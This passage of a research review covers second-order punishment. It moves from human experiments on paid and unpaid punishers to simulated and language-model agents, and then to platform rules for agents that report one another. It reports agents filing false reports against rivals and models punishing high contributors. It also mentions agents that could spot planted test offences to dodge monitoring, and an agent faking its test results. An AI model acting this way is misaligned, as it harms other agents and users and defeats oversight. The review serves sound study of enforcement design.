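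There is more direct evidence that payment changes what people think the game is for. When 403 people imagined playing, 72% of those with a paid observer thought the purpose was to maximise earnings rather than reach a fair outcome, compared with 53% of those with an unpaid one. Those with a paid observer trusted her only slightly less, and the difference could be due to chance. However, the bonus came from the experimenters, so players may have inferred more from it about what the experimenters wanted than about the observer's motives.

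### A fee that only selfish players could incur

A second experiment tested the effect of motives without the fear of unfair punishment. In *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) had 883 people in the United Kingdom play a game with two possible projects. The equal project pays £8 to each of three players. The unequal one pays £12 each to David and one other player but £6 to the third. Before David chooses a project, Anna decides whether the two players who would benefit from the unequal one must each pay a £2 fee if he chooses it.

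In one version, Anna would be left with £6, so the fee serves her interests. In the other, Ben would be left with £6, and the fee would cost Anna £2 as well as costing David. David's payoffs are the same in both versions. The unequal project pays him more even with the fee, and he runs no risk by choosing fairly. The experimenters used the strategy method to learn what each person in David's position would do with and without a fee.

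| | Fee protects Anna | Fee protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the equal project without a fee | 47.2% | 38.5% |
| Chose the equal project with a fee | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| Chose it only with a fee | 14.1% | 20.9% |
| Chose it only without a fee | 13.4% | 4.1% |

The self-serving fee persuaded about as many people to choose fairly as it discouraged. The fee that protected Ben raised fair choices by 17 percentage points. Fear of unfair punishment can't explain the difference, so either the punisher's apparent motive or her personal sacrifice must matter in its own right.

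Nosenzo and colleagues also asked uninvolved participants to guess how appropriate others considered each choice, on a scale of 1 to 5. A self-serving fee made the selfish choice seem more appropriate. In the version where Anna would lose out, the fee reduced the expected gap between the ratings of the equal and unequal projects from 1.76 points to 0.62, with the equal project rated higher. Where Ben would lose out, the fee raised the gap from 1.11 to 1.41.

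A small model shows how this could cancel out the financial effect of a fee. Let S be the gap between the two ratings, f the fee and K the weight that David gives to other people's approval. The unequal project earns him £4 more before the fee, so he chooses the equal one if

K × S ≥ 4 − f

Given the average ratings above, K must be at least 2.3 without a self-serving fee (4 ÷ 1.76) and 3.2 with one (2 ÷ 0.62). The fee makes David harder to persuade even though it halves his gain from the selfish choice. When the fee protects Ben, the threshold falls from 3.6 to 1.4. The model overestimates the harm, because it predicts that a self-serving fee would reduce fair choices overall, and they hardly changed.

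Some of the difference between the versions arose when Anna imposed no fee. More people chose the equal project when she could have protected herself but didn't, perhaps because they appreciated her restraint. Her sacrifice in the other version may also have made the fee more effective. *The motive matters* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2024), the published version of the study, reports that the message about what is right was somewhat weaker when punishing cost the punisher less.

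Anna's self-interest also differs from a paid observer's, because she gains if David behaves well, whereas an observer with a bonus gains by punishing him however he behaves. The experiment shows that a selfish motive can weaken punishment even when fair players face no threat, but not how much of the drop in the $20 game came from the motive and how much from the threat.

### Rules that protect fair players

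For some of the 1,011 players in Alam and Rai's fourth experiment, the observer could take $10 only from someone who had kept all the money, so anyone who shared was safe. For the rest, the observer could take it from anyone. The restriction increased sharing with both paid and unpaid observers, but significantly more with paid ones, and it eliminated the negative effect of payment.

Any of the explanations so far can account for this. The restriction removed the fear of punishment for sharing, which was greater with paid observers. It also increased the financial incentive to share. If observers kept punishing selfish players as often as in the repeated game, the extra loss from keeping rose from $4.90 to $7.20 with a paid observer, and from $4.30 to $5.10 with an unpaid one. Finally, it showed players that the penalty was meant to discourage selfishness. Alam and Rai acknowledge that their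 experiments don't separate how players expected punishers to behave from what players perceived as the norm.

The restriction is easy to impose in a laboratory, where a computer records who shared. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to establish who behaved fairly before the rule can protect them, and the group is often paying Anna to make that judgement.

A less demanding remedy is to require punishers to explain their decisions. Xiao and Tan, in *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, studied a game in which a sender could lie to a receiver, and a third party who knew whether the sender had lied could punish the sender. Most third parties who could profit from punishing did so whether or not the sender had lied. When they had to explain their decisions, significantly more of them punished liars and spared honest senders. Senders were also more likely to regard the punishment as legitimate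 and to behave honestly.

A group can also pay a punisher a fixed salary instead of a fee for each punishment. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, gave one person in a public goods game the power to punish a player, and let the players who were not the target help or hinder that authority. When players could see the authority's decisions clearly, they were more willing to help one on a salary than one who kept the penalties, even after the researchers accounted for the players' own financial interests. When players saw the decisions less clearly, support fell for salaried authorities but not for those who kept the penalties. So how a group pays its punishers affects whether other members will back them up. However, a salary gives a punisher no more reason to punish someone than to leave them alone.

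### Why people choose paid punishers anyway

Alam and Rai tested whether groups would avoid bounties that reduce cooperation. They let 399 people in Ben's position choose what kind of observer they wanted, if any, and told them to choose whatever would earn them the most. The experimenters calculated the participants' expected earnings from how often people had shared in the first experiment.

| Choice | Share of receivers | Expected earnings |
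|---|---|---|
| No observer | 33% | $5.84 |
| Unpaid observer | 24.5% | $5.93 |
| Paid observer | 42.5% | $4.87 |

Most of those who wanted a paid observer also wanted the $10 penalty. This combination was the most popular choice, but it gave the lowest expected earnings, $4.73, about a dollar (19%) less than with no observer.

Of 286 people who heard how the game worked, 89% expected a bonus to make observers punish more, and 85% expected an observer to make sharing more likely. Most (63%) reasonably but wrongly concluded that receivers would earn more with a paid observer. They correctly predicted how much observers would punish but misjudged how players would respond.

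People's position in the game may make the mistake more likely. When 398 people imagined playing with a paid observer, 78% of those in Ben's place thought that players like David cared more about making money than about fair treatment, compared with 49% of those in David's place. If Ben assumes that David responds only to money, he will see a bounty as an obvious remedy.

The receivers chose only once and never saw the results. In the experiments with punishment funds, students often disliked a rule at first but came to prefer it after seeing what it earned them. Receivers might likewise stop choosing paid observers after a few disappointing rounds, though outside a laboratory they would find it harder to tell that the bounty was the cause.

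### Bounties and rewards given afterwards

The bonus in the $20 game was a bounty, a payment fixed in advance for every act of punishment, whoever the target was. A peer giving a second-order reward, by contrast, first sees what Anna did and considers whether David deserved it, then decides whether to give her anything. Alam and Rai tested only the bounty, so their results aren't evidence that peer rewards for justified punishment reduce cooperation.

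Suppose punishing costs Anna 4 points. With a bounty of 5, she gains 1 point whether she punishes David, who contributed nothing, or Clara, who contributed everything. The same bounty would pay for false accusations, including false reports by artificial agents. Now suppose that instead of the bounty, there is a 60% chance that a peer gives her 8 points if she punishes David, and a 10% chance if she punishes Clara. On average, she gains 0.8 points by punishing David (0.6 × 8 − 4) and loses 3.2 by punishing Clara (0.1 × 8 − 4), so it is worthwhile to punish only the free rider.

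Rewarding punishers depends on peers who know what the target did and are willing to pay. In the direct comparison of second-order incentives, the Canadian students knew exactly who had contributed and still gave punishers nothing extra. If rewards became routine, people might also begin to suspect that punishers were acting for the reward. But people often trust unpaid punishers even though they may be seeking a better reputation, so a possible selfish motive doesn't make punishment worthless as a signal of trustworthiness.

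In the experiment that barred punishment of fair players, observers could earn a bonus only by punishing selfish players, and sharing did not decline. This suggests that a payment does less harm if it depends on what the target did. But a fixed rule protected the fair players in that experiment, whereas a peer's reward depends on a judgement that may be careless or biased. A direct test would use the same $20 game and let an uninvolved person decide whether to pay Anna after seeing both David's choice and her response. Comparing this with a bounty that paid Anna the same amount on average would show whether players keep sharing when the punisher's income depends on someone else's approval.

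## Simulated and language-model agents that can sanction non-punishers

Researchers run experiments on people to measure how willing they are to support punishers. When the players are programs, researchers can write that willingness into them and see what follows, or leave it out and see whether it appears anyway. In most of the work with programs that is relevant to second-order sanctions, researchers have written it in. No published experiment appears to have measured whether language-model agents (programs in which a large language model chooses the actions) punish non-punishers or reward punishers without instructions to do so.

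### A model with rewards and punishments at two levels

Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation*, built a mathematical model in which strategies that earn more become more common. In each round, David can first pay 1 point to help Ben. Anna, who has watched, can then pay to reward David for helping or punish him for refusing. Finally, Emma can pay to reward Anna for doing so or punish her for doing nothing.

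Each point spent on a reward or punishment raises or lowers the recipient's earnings by μ points, and each level costs δ times as much as the one before. If δ is ½ and μ is 6, Anna spends 0.5 points to change David's earnings by 3, and Emma spends 0.25 to change Anna's by 1.5.

Okada and colleagues compared 24 sets of rules in a population with three types. Enforcers help others and use every reward and punishment the rules allow, at both levels. Passive cooperators help but never reward or punish anyone, and free riders do neither.

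When Anna can only punish, no second-level incentive sustains cooperation permanently. Once everybody helps, passive cooperators can spread by chance, as described earlier for individual punishment. If enforcers fall below 1/(μδ) of the population, a third in this example, free riders can take over. Rewarding punishers is no better at preventing this than punishing non-punishers.

Rewards for helping do prevent it, because somebody always deserves one. But they cost money in every round, so passive cooperators displace enforcers unless Emma's incentives also cover rewarding. If they do, cooperation can last, provided each point spent has a large enough effect.

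| What Emma can do | Condition for lasting cooperation | If δ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward people who rewarded helpers | μ > 1 + 1/δ | More than 3 |
| Punish people who didn't reward helpers | μ > 1/δ | More than 2 |
| Both, if Anna can also punish free riders | μ > (1 + δ)/(2δ) | More than 1.5 |

Second-order rewards alone do worst by this test, but they can do better when judged by how many enforcers a population needs before enforcement starts to spread. The next table gives the share of enforcers needed when everyone else is a free rider and when everyone else is a passive cooperator. The shares are calculated from the model's equations, with δ = ½ and rules under which Anna can only reward.

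| μ | Free riders, Emma rewards | Free riders, Emma punishes | Passive cooperators, Emma rewards | Passive cooperators, Emma punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 91% | 82% | Impossible | 86% |
| 3.5 | 61% | 60% | 80% | 67% |
| 6 | 34% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| 10 | 20% | 21% | 22% | 27% |

Okada and colleagues proved that rewards need fewer enforcers against free riders once μ is high enough. Here the threshold is 4.2, and the advantage is about one percentage point. Against passive cooperators, the advantage is somewhat larger and begins at μ = 5. As in Oliver's cost comparison, second-order rewards have the advantage only where enforcement can spread from less than half the population.

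Both results depend on the assumption that anyone who rewards or punishes at the first level also does so at the second. The model has no player who rewards David for helping but saves the 0.25 points it costs to reward Anna. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that such players would destabilise cooperation again, so the model stops the regress at the second level by assumption. They cite Kiyonari and Barclay's direct comparison as evidence for the link between levels, but people in those experiments supported rewarders and not punishers, so the evidence backs the assumption for reward but not for punishment.

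The model also requires rewards that give the recipient more than the giver spends. When δ is below 1, second-order rewards alone require a μ above 2, but many experiments use rewards that give one point for each point spent. The model does not include revenge or the punishment of cooperators.

### Agents with instructions to punish non-punishers

Language-model agents can follow a strategy described in ordinary English, so researchers don't have to turn it into equations. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) tested Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment in this way, using eight agents running on Meta's Llama 3 70B. The agents ate in two groups of four and split each bill equally, so each had a reason to order the expensive meal because the others would share its cost.

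The researchers wrote one of four strategies into each agent's prompt. "Moralists" ordered the cheap meal and punished agents who ordered the expensive one, agents who failed to punish them, and agents who failed to punish those non-punishers. "Cooperator-punishers" ordered the cheap meal and punished only agents who ordered the expensive one. "Easy-going cooperators" ordered the cheap meal and punished nobody. "Reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive meal until somebody punished them.

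After each meal, an agent compared its earnings with those of another agent chosen at random and might adopt that agent's strategy. The probability was

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(other agent's earnings − own earnings))

so an agent that was 3 points behind switched 95% of the time. There were six simulations of ten meals each.

| Penalty for the target, per point spent | Start: 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Start: 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going |
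|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators took over | Reluctant cooperators took over |
| 3 | Moralists and punishers remained | Only moralists remained |
| 6 | Only moralists remained | Moralists and punishers remained |

The agents followed their written strategies almost without error, so the study shows what happens among agents that have such a disposition, but not whether language models have it. The researchers let the model choose only the size of the penalty in the first row, and it apparently chose penalties too small to stop the reluctant cooperators from spreading.

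It is also unclear whether punishing non-punishers helped. Every simulation began with some moralists, so none shows how a society with only ordinary punishers would have done. Once all the agents order the cheap meal, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, and which of them becomes more common depends on chance. That is probably why moralists took over at a penalty of 6 from one starting point and at 3 from the other. With one run per cell, the table shows at most that explicit penalties removed the reluctant cooperators.

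### Models that could choose rewards or punishments

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave their agents no strategy. Seven agents running on the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round they chose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could spend up to 20 tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the receiver one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away.

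The study reports the ratio of punishments to rewards instead of the amounts, but the amounts can be estimated from the agents' earnings. An agent that contributes nothing and sanctions nobody in a group of such agents earns 40 tokens a round. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the total, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, and each token spent on punishment destroys four. So

average earnings = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × average spent on punishment

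The fifth column solves this for the spending on punishment.

| Model | Contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Tokens spent on punishment per round | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 1.1 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 1.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0.7 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.0 | 48.1 |
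| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 2.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 1.3 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 0.5 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 0.5 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 0.9 | 39.8 |

Dividing by the ratios gives a rough estimate of how much the models spent on rewards. In each round, Llama spent about 18 of its 20 tokens on them, DeepSeek-V3 about 14, o1-preview about 6 and most of the others between 1 and 4. GPT-4o punished too little for this method to work. Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people in the experiment the design copies punished 1.66 times for every reward.

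The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which contributed less than the other four models. Agents using o1-mini ended up contributing nothing, and wrote that this would maximise their payoff. Agents using o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened, while those using o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and free riding. At high effort, o3-mini punished the most and earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if no agent had contributed or punished.

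Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating. The comparison between models supports this, but across the three versions of o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6, although free riding was also most common at high effort. The high-effort figures come from a single run, as do those for o1-preview. The models with and without extended reasoning also differ in how their developers trained them, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference in cooperation.

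Agents could not use second-order sanctions in this game because each round had only one sanctioning stage and the agents' labels changed between rounds. An agent that saw another punish a free rider could not identify the punisher later to reward it.

Language models may also punish more when they have no way to reward. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), four models and more than 1,000 people played an observer who saw somebody divide 30 points with another person. The observer had 10 points and could pay between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings, but could not reward anyone. All four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) punished more often than people did. Their punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and depended less on the price than people's did. In the public goods game, where it could also reward, DeepSeek-V3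 punished about once for every 20 rewards.

Models also differ from one another when punishment is the only option. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a similar task and reports that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 punished often, while Qwen 2.5 rarely did.

### Punishment that falls on the highest contributors

Punishment helps a group only if it hits the right targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a public goods game with the same numbers as the York experiment. Four agents played ten rounds, and each punishment point took three tokens from its target, who never learned who had assigned it.

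The second and third columns below show the change in punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means that high contributors were punished more.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Extra punishment per token contributed, all rounds | The same, first round only | Effect of the punishment stage on final contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.3 |
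| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | −2.2 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −2.0 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | −2.2 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.5 |

Models of three of the six sizes clearly punished high contributors more, and the largest model punished low contributors. The option to punish did not raise contributions at any model size. In the experiment with students in St. Gallen that Teo used for comparison, it raised them by about 12 tokens in the final round.

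These agents don't seem to have punished cooperators out of revenge, as people often do. How much punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it gave in the next. Teo suggests that the agents instead punished the most conspicuous contributor from the start. That fits the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the one with 7 billion punished low contributors at first and high ones only later.

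Teo describes the result as unstable, because its direction changed with model size and its strength varied with prompt wording. The software also recorded any answer it couldn't read as a decision to punish nobody. The pattern may well be limited to one family of fairly small models. If it occurs elsewhere, agents that rewarded every punisher would mostly be rewarding attacks on cooperators.

### Predicting how people react to wrongdoing

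The most capable models in this research answered a survey rather than playing a game. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected 450 short descriptions of everyday misconduct and asked 871 people in the United States how various observers would and should respond. They then put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B.

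The paper calls this "second-order social reasoning" because it concerns expectations about who will enforce a norm. Most of the reactions (gossiping about the offender, confronting him, reporting him or avoiding him) are first-order in the terms used for the experiments above. No question covered how people would treat an observer who did nothing.

People expected inaction more often from observers who knew the offender less well. Doing nothing made up 22% of the expected responses from family and close friends, 38% from acquaintances and colleagues, and 60% from strangers. The models predicted too many sanctions, and their predictions were least accurate for strangers. Some open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 percentage points. When asked what observers should do, models tended to shift from gossip to open confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

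A model that predicts nearly everybody will intervene could easily treat a passive stranger as having failed in a duty, even though most people would have expected the stranger not to intervene. The survey measured only predictions, so this is a guess about how models would act. Liu's observers and Guzman Piedrahita's players show that how readily a model punishes can change a lot with the options available to it.

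### The missing measurement

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, came closest to observing spontaneous second-order punishment. Seven GPT-4 agents took a test on which cheating gained about 30 points, then took turns discussing the scores. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompts specified how vengeful and bold each agent should be but didn't mention punishing non-punishers.

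According to the study's summary, the agents developed a norm of punishing those who don't punish cheats, but the results describe punishment of agents that did punish them. In two of the ten runs with vengeful and bold agents, almost everyone cheated, and agents that punished cheating were then punished themselves because the others judged that they were disrupting order. In two more runs, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent that had punished a different cheat. Both are second-order punishment, but they leave agents worse off for enforcing the rule.

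In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B propose rules and vote on them. In 30 runs, ten of them in a public goods game with a punishment option, no agent proposed that members should pay to punish one another. An automated search for good rules did find such a rule, which told agents to spend a token on punishing anyone who contributed less than the maximum. One of the agents' own typical rules took 5% from members who contributed too little, but they made no one responsible for imposing the penalty. In the public goods game, the experimenters removed the poorest agent every ten rounds, which gave agents a good reason not to spend money on punishment.

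In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) studied partner choice among agents running on four small models. They had the agents rate one another after each round of a public goods game and used the ratings to form later groups. Agents that contributed less than their partners got worse ratings and became less likely to be chosen. The game had no punishment, so the results also don't show how the agents would have rated a punisher.

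Other recent designs cover only first-order punishment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a fishing game in which agents decide whether to punish others for overusing a shared resource. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) includes a marketplace that tests whether agents pay to punish cheats or leave it to others (second-order free riding), but it does not test how other agents respond to such free riding.

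The missing experiment would be cheap to run. A researcher could put an agent in place of Kiyonari and Barclay's students, give the punisher and the non-punisher the same final earnings, and let the agent pay to reward or fine either one. The prompt would have to avoid hinting at what a good group member does, and the researcher would need to vary the order and the labels because Teo's results changed so much with wording.

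A harder problem, which Gupta and colleagues warn about, is that models may reproduce what they learned in training about standard games instead of working out what to do. The literature on punishing free riders is large, so a model that recognised the game might give the textbook answer. This would be less likely if the same choice were set in an ordinary task. For example, a model could decide which of two software agents to work with after only one of them reported a third for faking its test results.

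## Setting rewards and penalties for enforcers among artificial agents

The operator of a platform for artificial agents can write incentives for enforcement into its rules instead of relying on any existing tendency of the models to sanction. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) compared five sets of rules for language-model agents that could report one another's misconduct. Some agents filed false reports against rivals, so the rules had to restrain enforcers as well as offenders.

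### Reports in three competitive settings

In the first setting, 16 to 64 agents advertised products on a social network, where 64 simulated users voted for the posts they preferred. In the second, 16 to 64 chatbots competed in pairs to give the better answer to a question. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished in a lake whose stock would collapse if they took too much. Each setting had written norms adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards. Agents could report one another in any of the 15 rounds, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing from then on.

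Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training a model on harmful advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three settings. They made the others with prompts, which ranged from instructions to win at all costs to instructions to openly misuse the reports. The good agents received either matching training on sound advice and secure code or friendly instructions.

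| Rule | What the platform does with a report | What happens to a reporter whose report fails |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target at once | Nothing |
| Checked | Has a small model examine the target's recent actions, and removes clear offenders | Nothing |
| Backfire | Does the same check | The platform removes the reporter |
| RepVote | Checks the target once enough reliable agents have reported it | The reporter's reliability score falls |
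| EscRepVote | Does the same as RepVote | The score falls, and each further failure takes more confirmed reports to offset |

Under the naive rule, agents trained on harmful advice did a lot of damage in the advertising and chatbot settings, where the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as offenders. In the fishing game, the same kind of agent mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that an advertiser benefits when any rival is removed, whereas a fisher benefits most when those who overfish are removed. If so, the incentive to accuse compliant agents depends on what the agents are competing for.

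### A reliability score with growing penalties

The last two rules give every reporter a reliability score. If the platform has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected w of them, the score under EscRepVote is

reliability = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + w))

RepVote adds w in place of the last term. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When it reports another agent, the platform adds its score to the target's suspicion total. Once the total reaches 2/3, the small model examines the target, and the platform removes the target if the model finds a clear violation. The platform then updates the scores of every agent that reported the target and resets the total to zero.

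A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone. Under EscRepVote, an agent with one rejected report needs support from one other agent with the same score, and an agent with two rejected reports needs support from three others. The next table shows how hard it is for an agent to recover its starting score.

| Rejected reports | Score, RepVote | Score, EscRepVote | Confirmed reports needed to return to 2/3, RepVote | The same, EscRepVote |
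|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

Under RepVote, an agent can offset each false report with two accurate ones, so up to 33 of its first 100 reports could be false without its score ever falling below 2/3, compared with up to 5 under EscRepVote.

The best rule removed the same share of offenders as the naive rule, but removed compliant agents at half the rate. Ye and Steinhardt also scored each rule on how well it separated offenders from compliant agents over the whole run, in 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. A score of 1 meant the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

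| Rule | Median score | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Checked | 1.9 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Backfire | 2.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| RepVote | 1.9 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| EscRepVote | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

EscRepVote beat the naive rule in all 12 combinations and came first or second in 11. It needed less checking than the Checked rule in 8 combinations. Backfire did best against agents explicitly told to misuse reports, because each lie gave the platform a reason to remove the liar. But it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake or whose accurate report the small model had wrongly rejected. For chatbots trained on harmful advice, it did worse than chance.

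The scores may be somewhat unfair to the naive rule. An agent counted as an offender only if it broke a norm during the run, so a bad agent that lost its place before breaking one could count as compliant.

EscRepVote has a weakness that would barely show in 15 rounds. Its penalties keep growing no matter how many accurate reports an agent files, so any steady rate of error eventually destroys the agent's influence. An honest agent that is wrong once in 20 reports would have a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. A platform could avoid this by giving less weight to old reports, but that would also let liars recover.

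None of the five rules gave agents a reason to report. An agent that never reported anyone kept its starting score, so the experiment didn't test a remedy for agents that leave enforcement to others. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that later work could add small bonuses for confirmed reports or make agents review one another from time to time. They warn that each addition would create its own opportunities for abuse.

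### How rewards increase the temptation to lie

Some simple arithmetic shows how such incentives interact. The inequalities and numbers are an illustration and don't come from any of the studies.

Suppose that it costs an agent k to investigate and report an offender, and that a confirmed report earns it a reward r. If it does nothing, the platform detects this with probability p and fines it f. Honest enforcement pays when

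r + p × f > k

With k = 1, a reward of 2 is enough by itself. A fine of 2 is also enough if the platform detects more than half of the agents that do nothing.

Now suppose that an agent accuses an innocent rival. If the accusation succeeds, the accuser collects the reward and a gain g from having one competitor fewer. With probability d, a check exposes the accusation, and the accuser loses L instead. A false accusation pays when

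(1 − d) × (r + g) − d × L > k

With k = 1, g = 3, d = 0.5 and no reward, a penalty of 1 is just enough to remove the profit. With a reward of 2, the penalty has to be 3. The next table gives the penalty needed for other rewards and detection rates.

| Chance that a check exposes a false accusation | No reward | Reward of 2 | Reward of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 15 | 23 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
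| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A fine for inaction can create the same temptation if it also falls on agents with nothing to report. If such an agent has a 50% chance of paying a fine of 2, a false report saves it 1 point on average. With d = 0.5 and no reward, the penalty needed again rises from 1 to 3.

A very large penalty isn't a safe answer, because checks sometimes reject accurate reports. If this happens with probability e and there are no fines for inaction, honest reporting pays when

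(1 − e) × r − e × L > k

With r = 2, L = 3 and e = 20%, the left side is 1, so the penalty that deters liars also leaves honest agents with nothing to gain. If e falls to 10%, any penalty between 3 and 8 deters liars and keeps honest reporting worthwhile.

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, reached similar conclusions with a fuller model of employees who report their employers. Larger rewards require tougher sanctions on false reports. Nobody reports if courts demand too much proof, but if they demand too little, employees report guilty and innocent firms alike, and firms no longer have a reason to obey the law. Making courts more accurate was the only change that always helped.

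Buccirossi and colleagues add that false reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes, although the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions in cases worth over $1 million. But those programmes can rely on courts and perjury laws to deter false reports. A platform for agents would need a substitute, such as a deposit that the reporter forfeits if the report proves false.

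### Paying enforcers when nobody breaks the rules

Rewards for catching offenders also become less effective as offenders become rare. If an enforcer gives up 1 unit of payoff every round to keep watch, and an offence occurs in one round out of 100, a reward of 2 units per catch brings in an average of only 0.02 units per round.

Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, analysed this problem for a type of blockchain service in which an operator processes transactions and paid validators are supposed to check the results. As long as the operator is honest, a validator that checks nothing earns the same fees as one that does the work, without the expense. Lee proposes that the system occasionally ask a randomly chosen validator for an intermediate result that only someone who has done the calculation should know. A validator that doesn't answer in time pays a penalty.

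When the operator is honest, checking is worthwhile if p × f is at least k, the same condition as in the earlier case without a reward. Lee estimates that checking costs about 14 cents per ten-minute period. With ten validators and a penalty of about $500, each validator would need to face a test only about once every 75 days. This is a calculation about validators who care only about money, not an experiment.

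*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) considers a different way to detect inaction in the same kind of service. When one validator proves that the operator has cheated, the validators that stayed silent lose part of their deposits. This requires no tests, but if every validator stays silent, none of them loses any of its deposit.

A platform for language-model agents could test them by planting a fake offence and seeing which agents report it, but an agent that can recognise planted offences could report only those. Lee's test is harder to evade because answering it requires the work that the validator is supposed to do. Rahman (2012) studied the general problem in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* and worked out when a contract can motivate a monitor whose observations take effort and are private.

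Enforcers may also need practice. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learned by trial and error to gather berries. One type of berry was poisonous and forbidden, and any agent that ate it changed colour. An agent gained a net 15 points for punishing a marked agent and lost 20 for punishing an unmarked one. The agents quickly learned not to punish unmarked agents, but some groups later went back to punishing indiscriminately. No group did so when the game also banned a harmless berry, which gave the agents more offenders to practise on.

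The extra rule raised the groups' total earnings only in the middle stages of training, because every justified punishment still destroyed 20 points. A random test keeps enforcers active with less waste than a pointless rule.

### Whether a good reputation can replace payment

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested whether being chosen as a partner would make up for the points given up to punish. Groups of five learning agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could give up 10 points to take 3 from another agent. Agents that punished a defector got 7 points back in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. Punishing a defector also raised an agent's public reputation, which others could use to choose partners.

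When punishing brought a net loss, the agents never learned to punish and cooperation failed, even if they could choose partners by reputation. Cooperation emerged in every version where punishing brought a net gain. The reward alone had to cover the cost of punishing, as in the first inequality when there is no fine.

One reason may be that cooperating and punishing counted toward the same reputation score. Cooperating earned 1 point and punishing a defector earned 2, so an agent could build a good reputation by cooperating and leave the punishing to others. Even with the larger reward, agents nearly always learned to choose cooperators but did not learn to favour punishers in general. They came to prefer partners that punished defectors and spared cooperators only where the partners themselves did all the punishing. A separate record of justified punishment might have given punishers a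 greater advantage.

### What each incentive requires

Fines, rewards and partner choice require different information, and agents can exploit each in a different way.

| | Fine for inaction | Reward for enforcing | Preference in choosing partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others must observe | That the agent could have acted and didn't | That the offence was real | Whom the agent punished, why, and that it is still the same agent |
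| Who bears the cost | Inactive agents, and whoever runs the tests | The platform or the offender | Agents that nobody chooses, and choosers who pass over a better partner |
| How agents can exploit it | File empty or false reports, or all keep silent | Accuse the innocent, or stage an offence with an accomplice | Trade good ratings, or start again under a new name |

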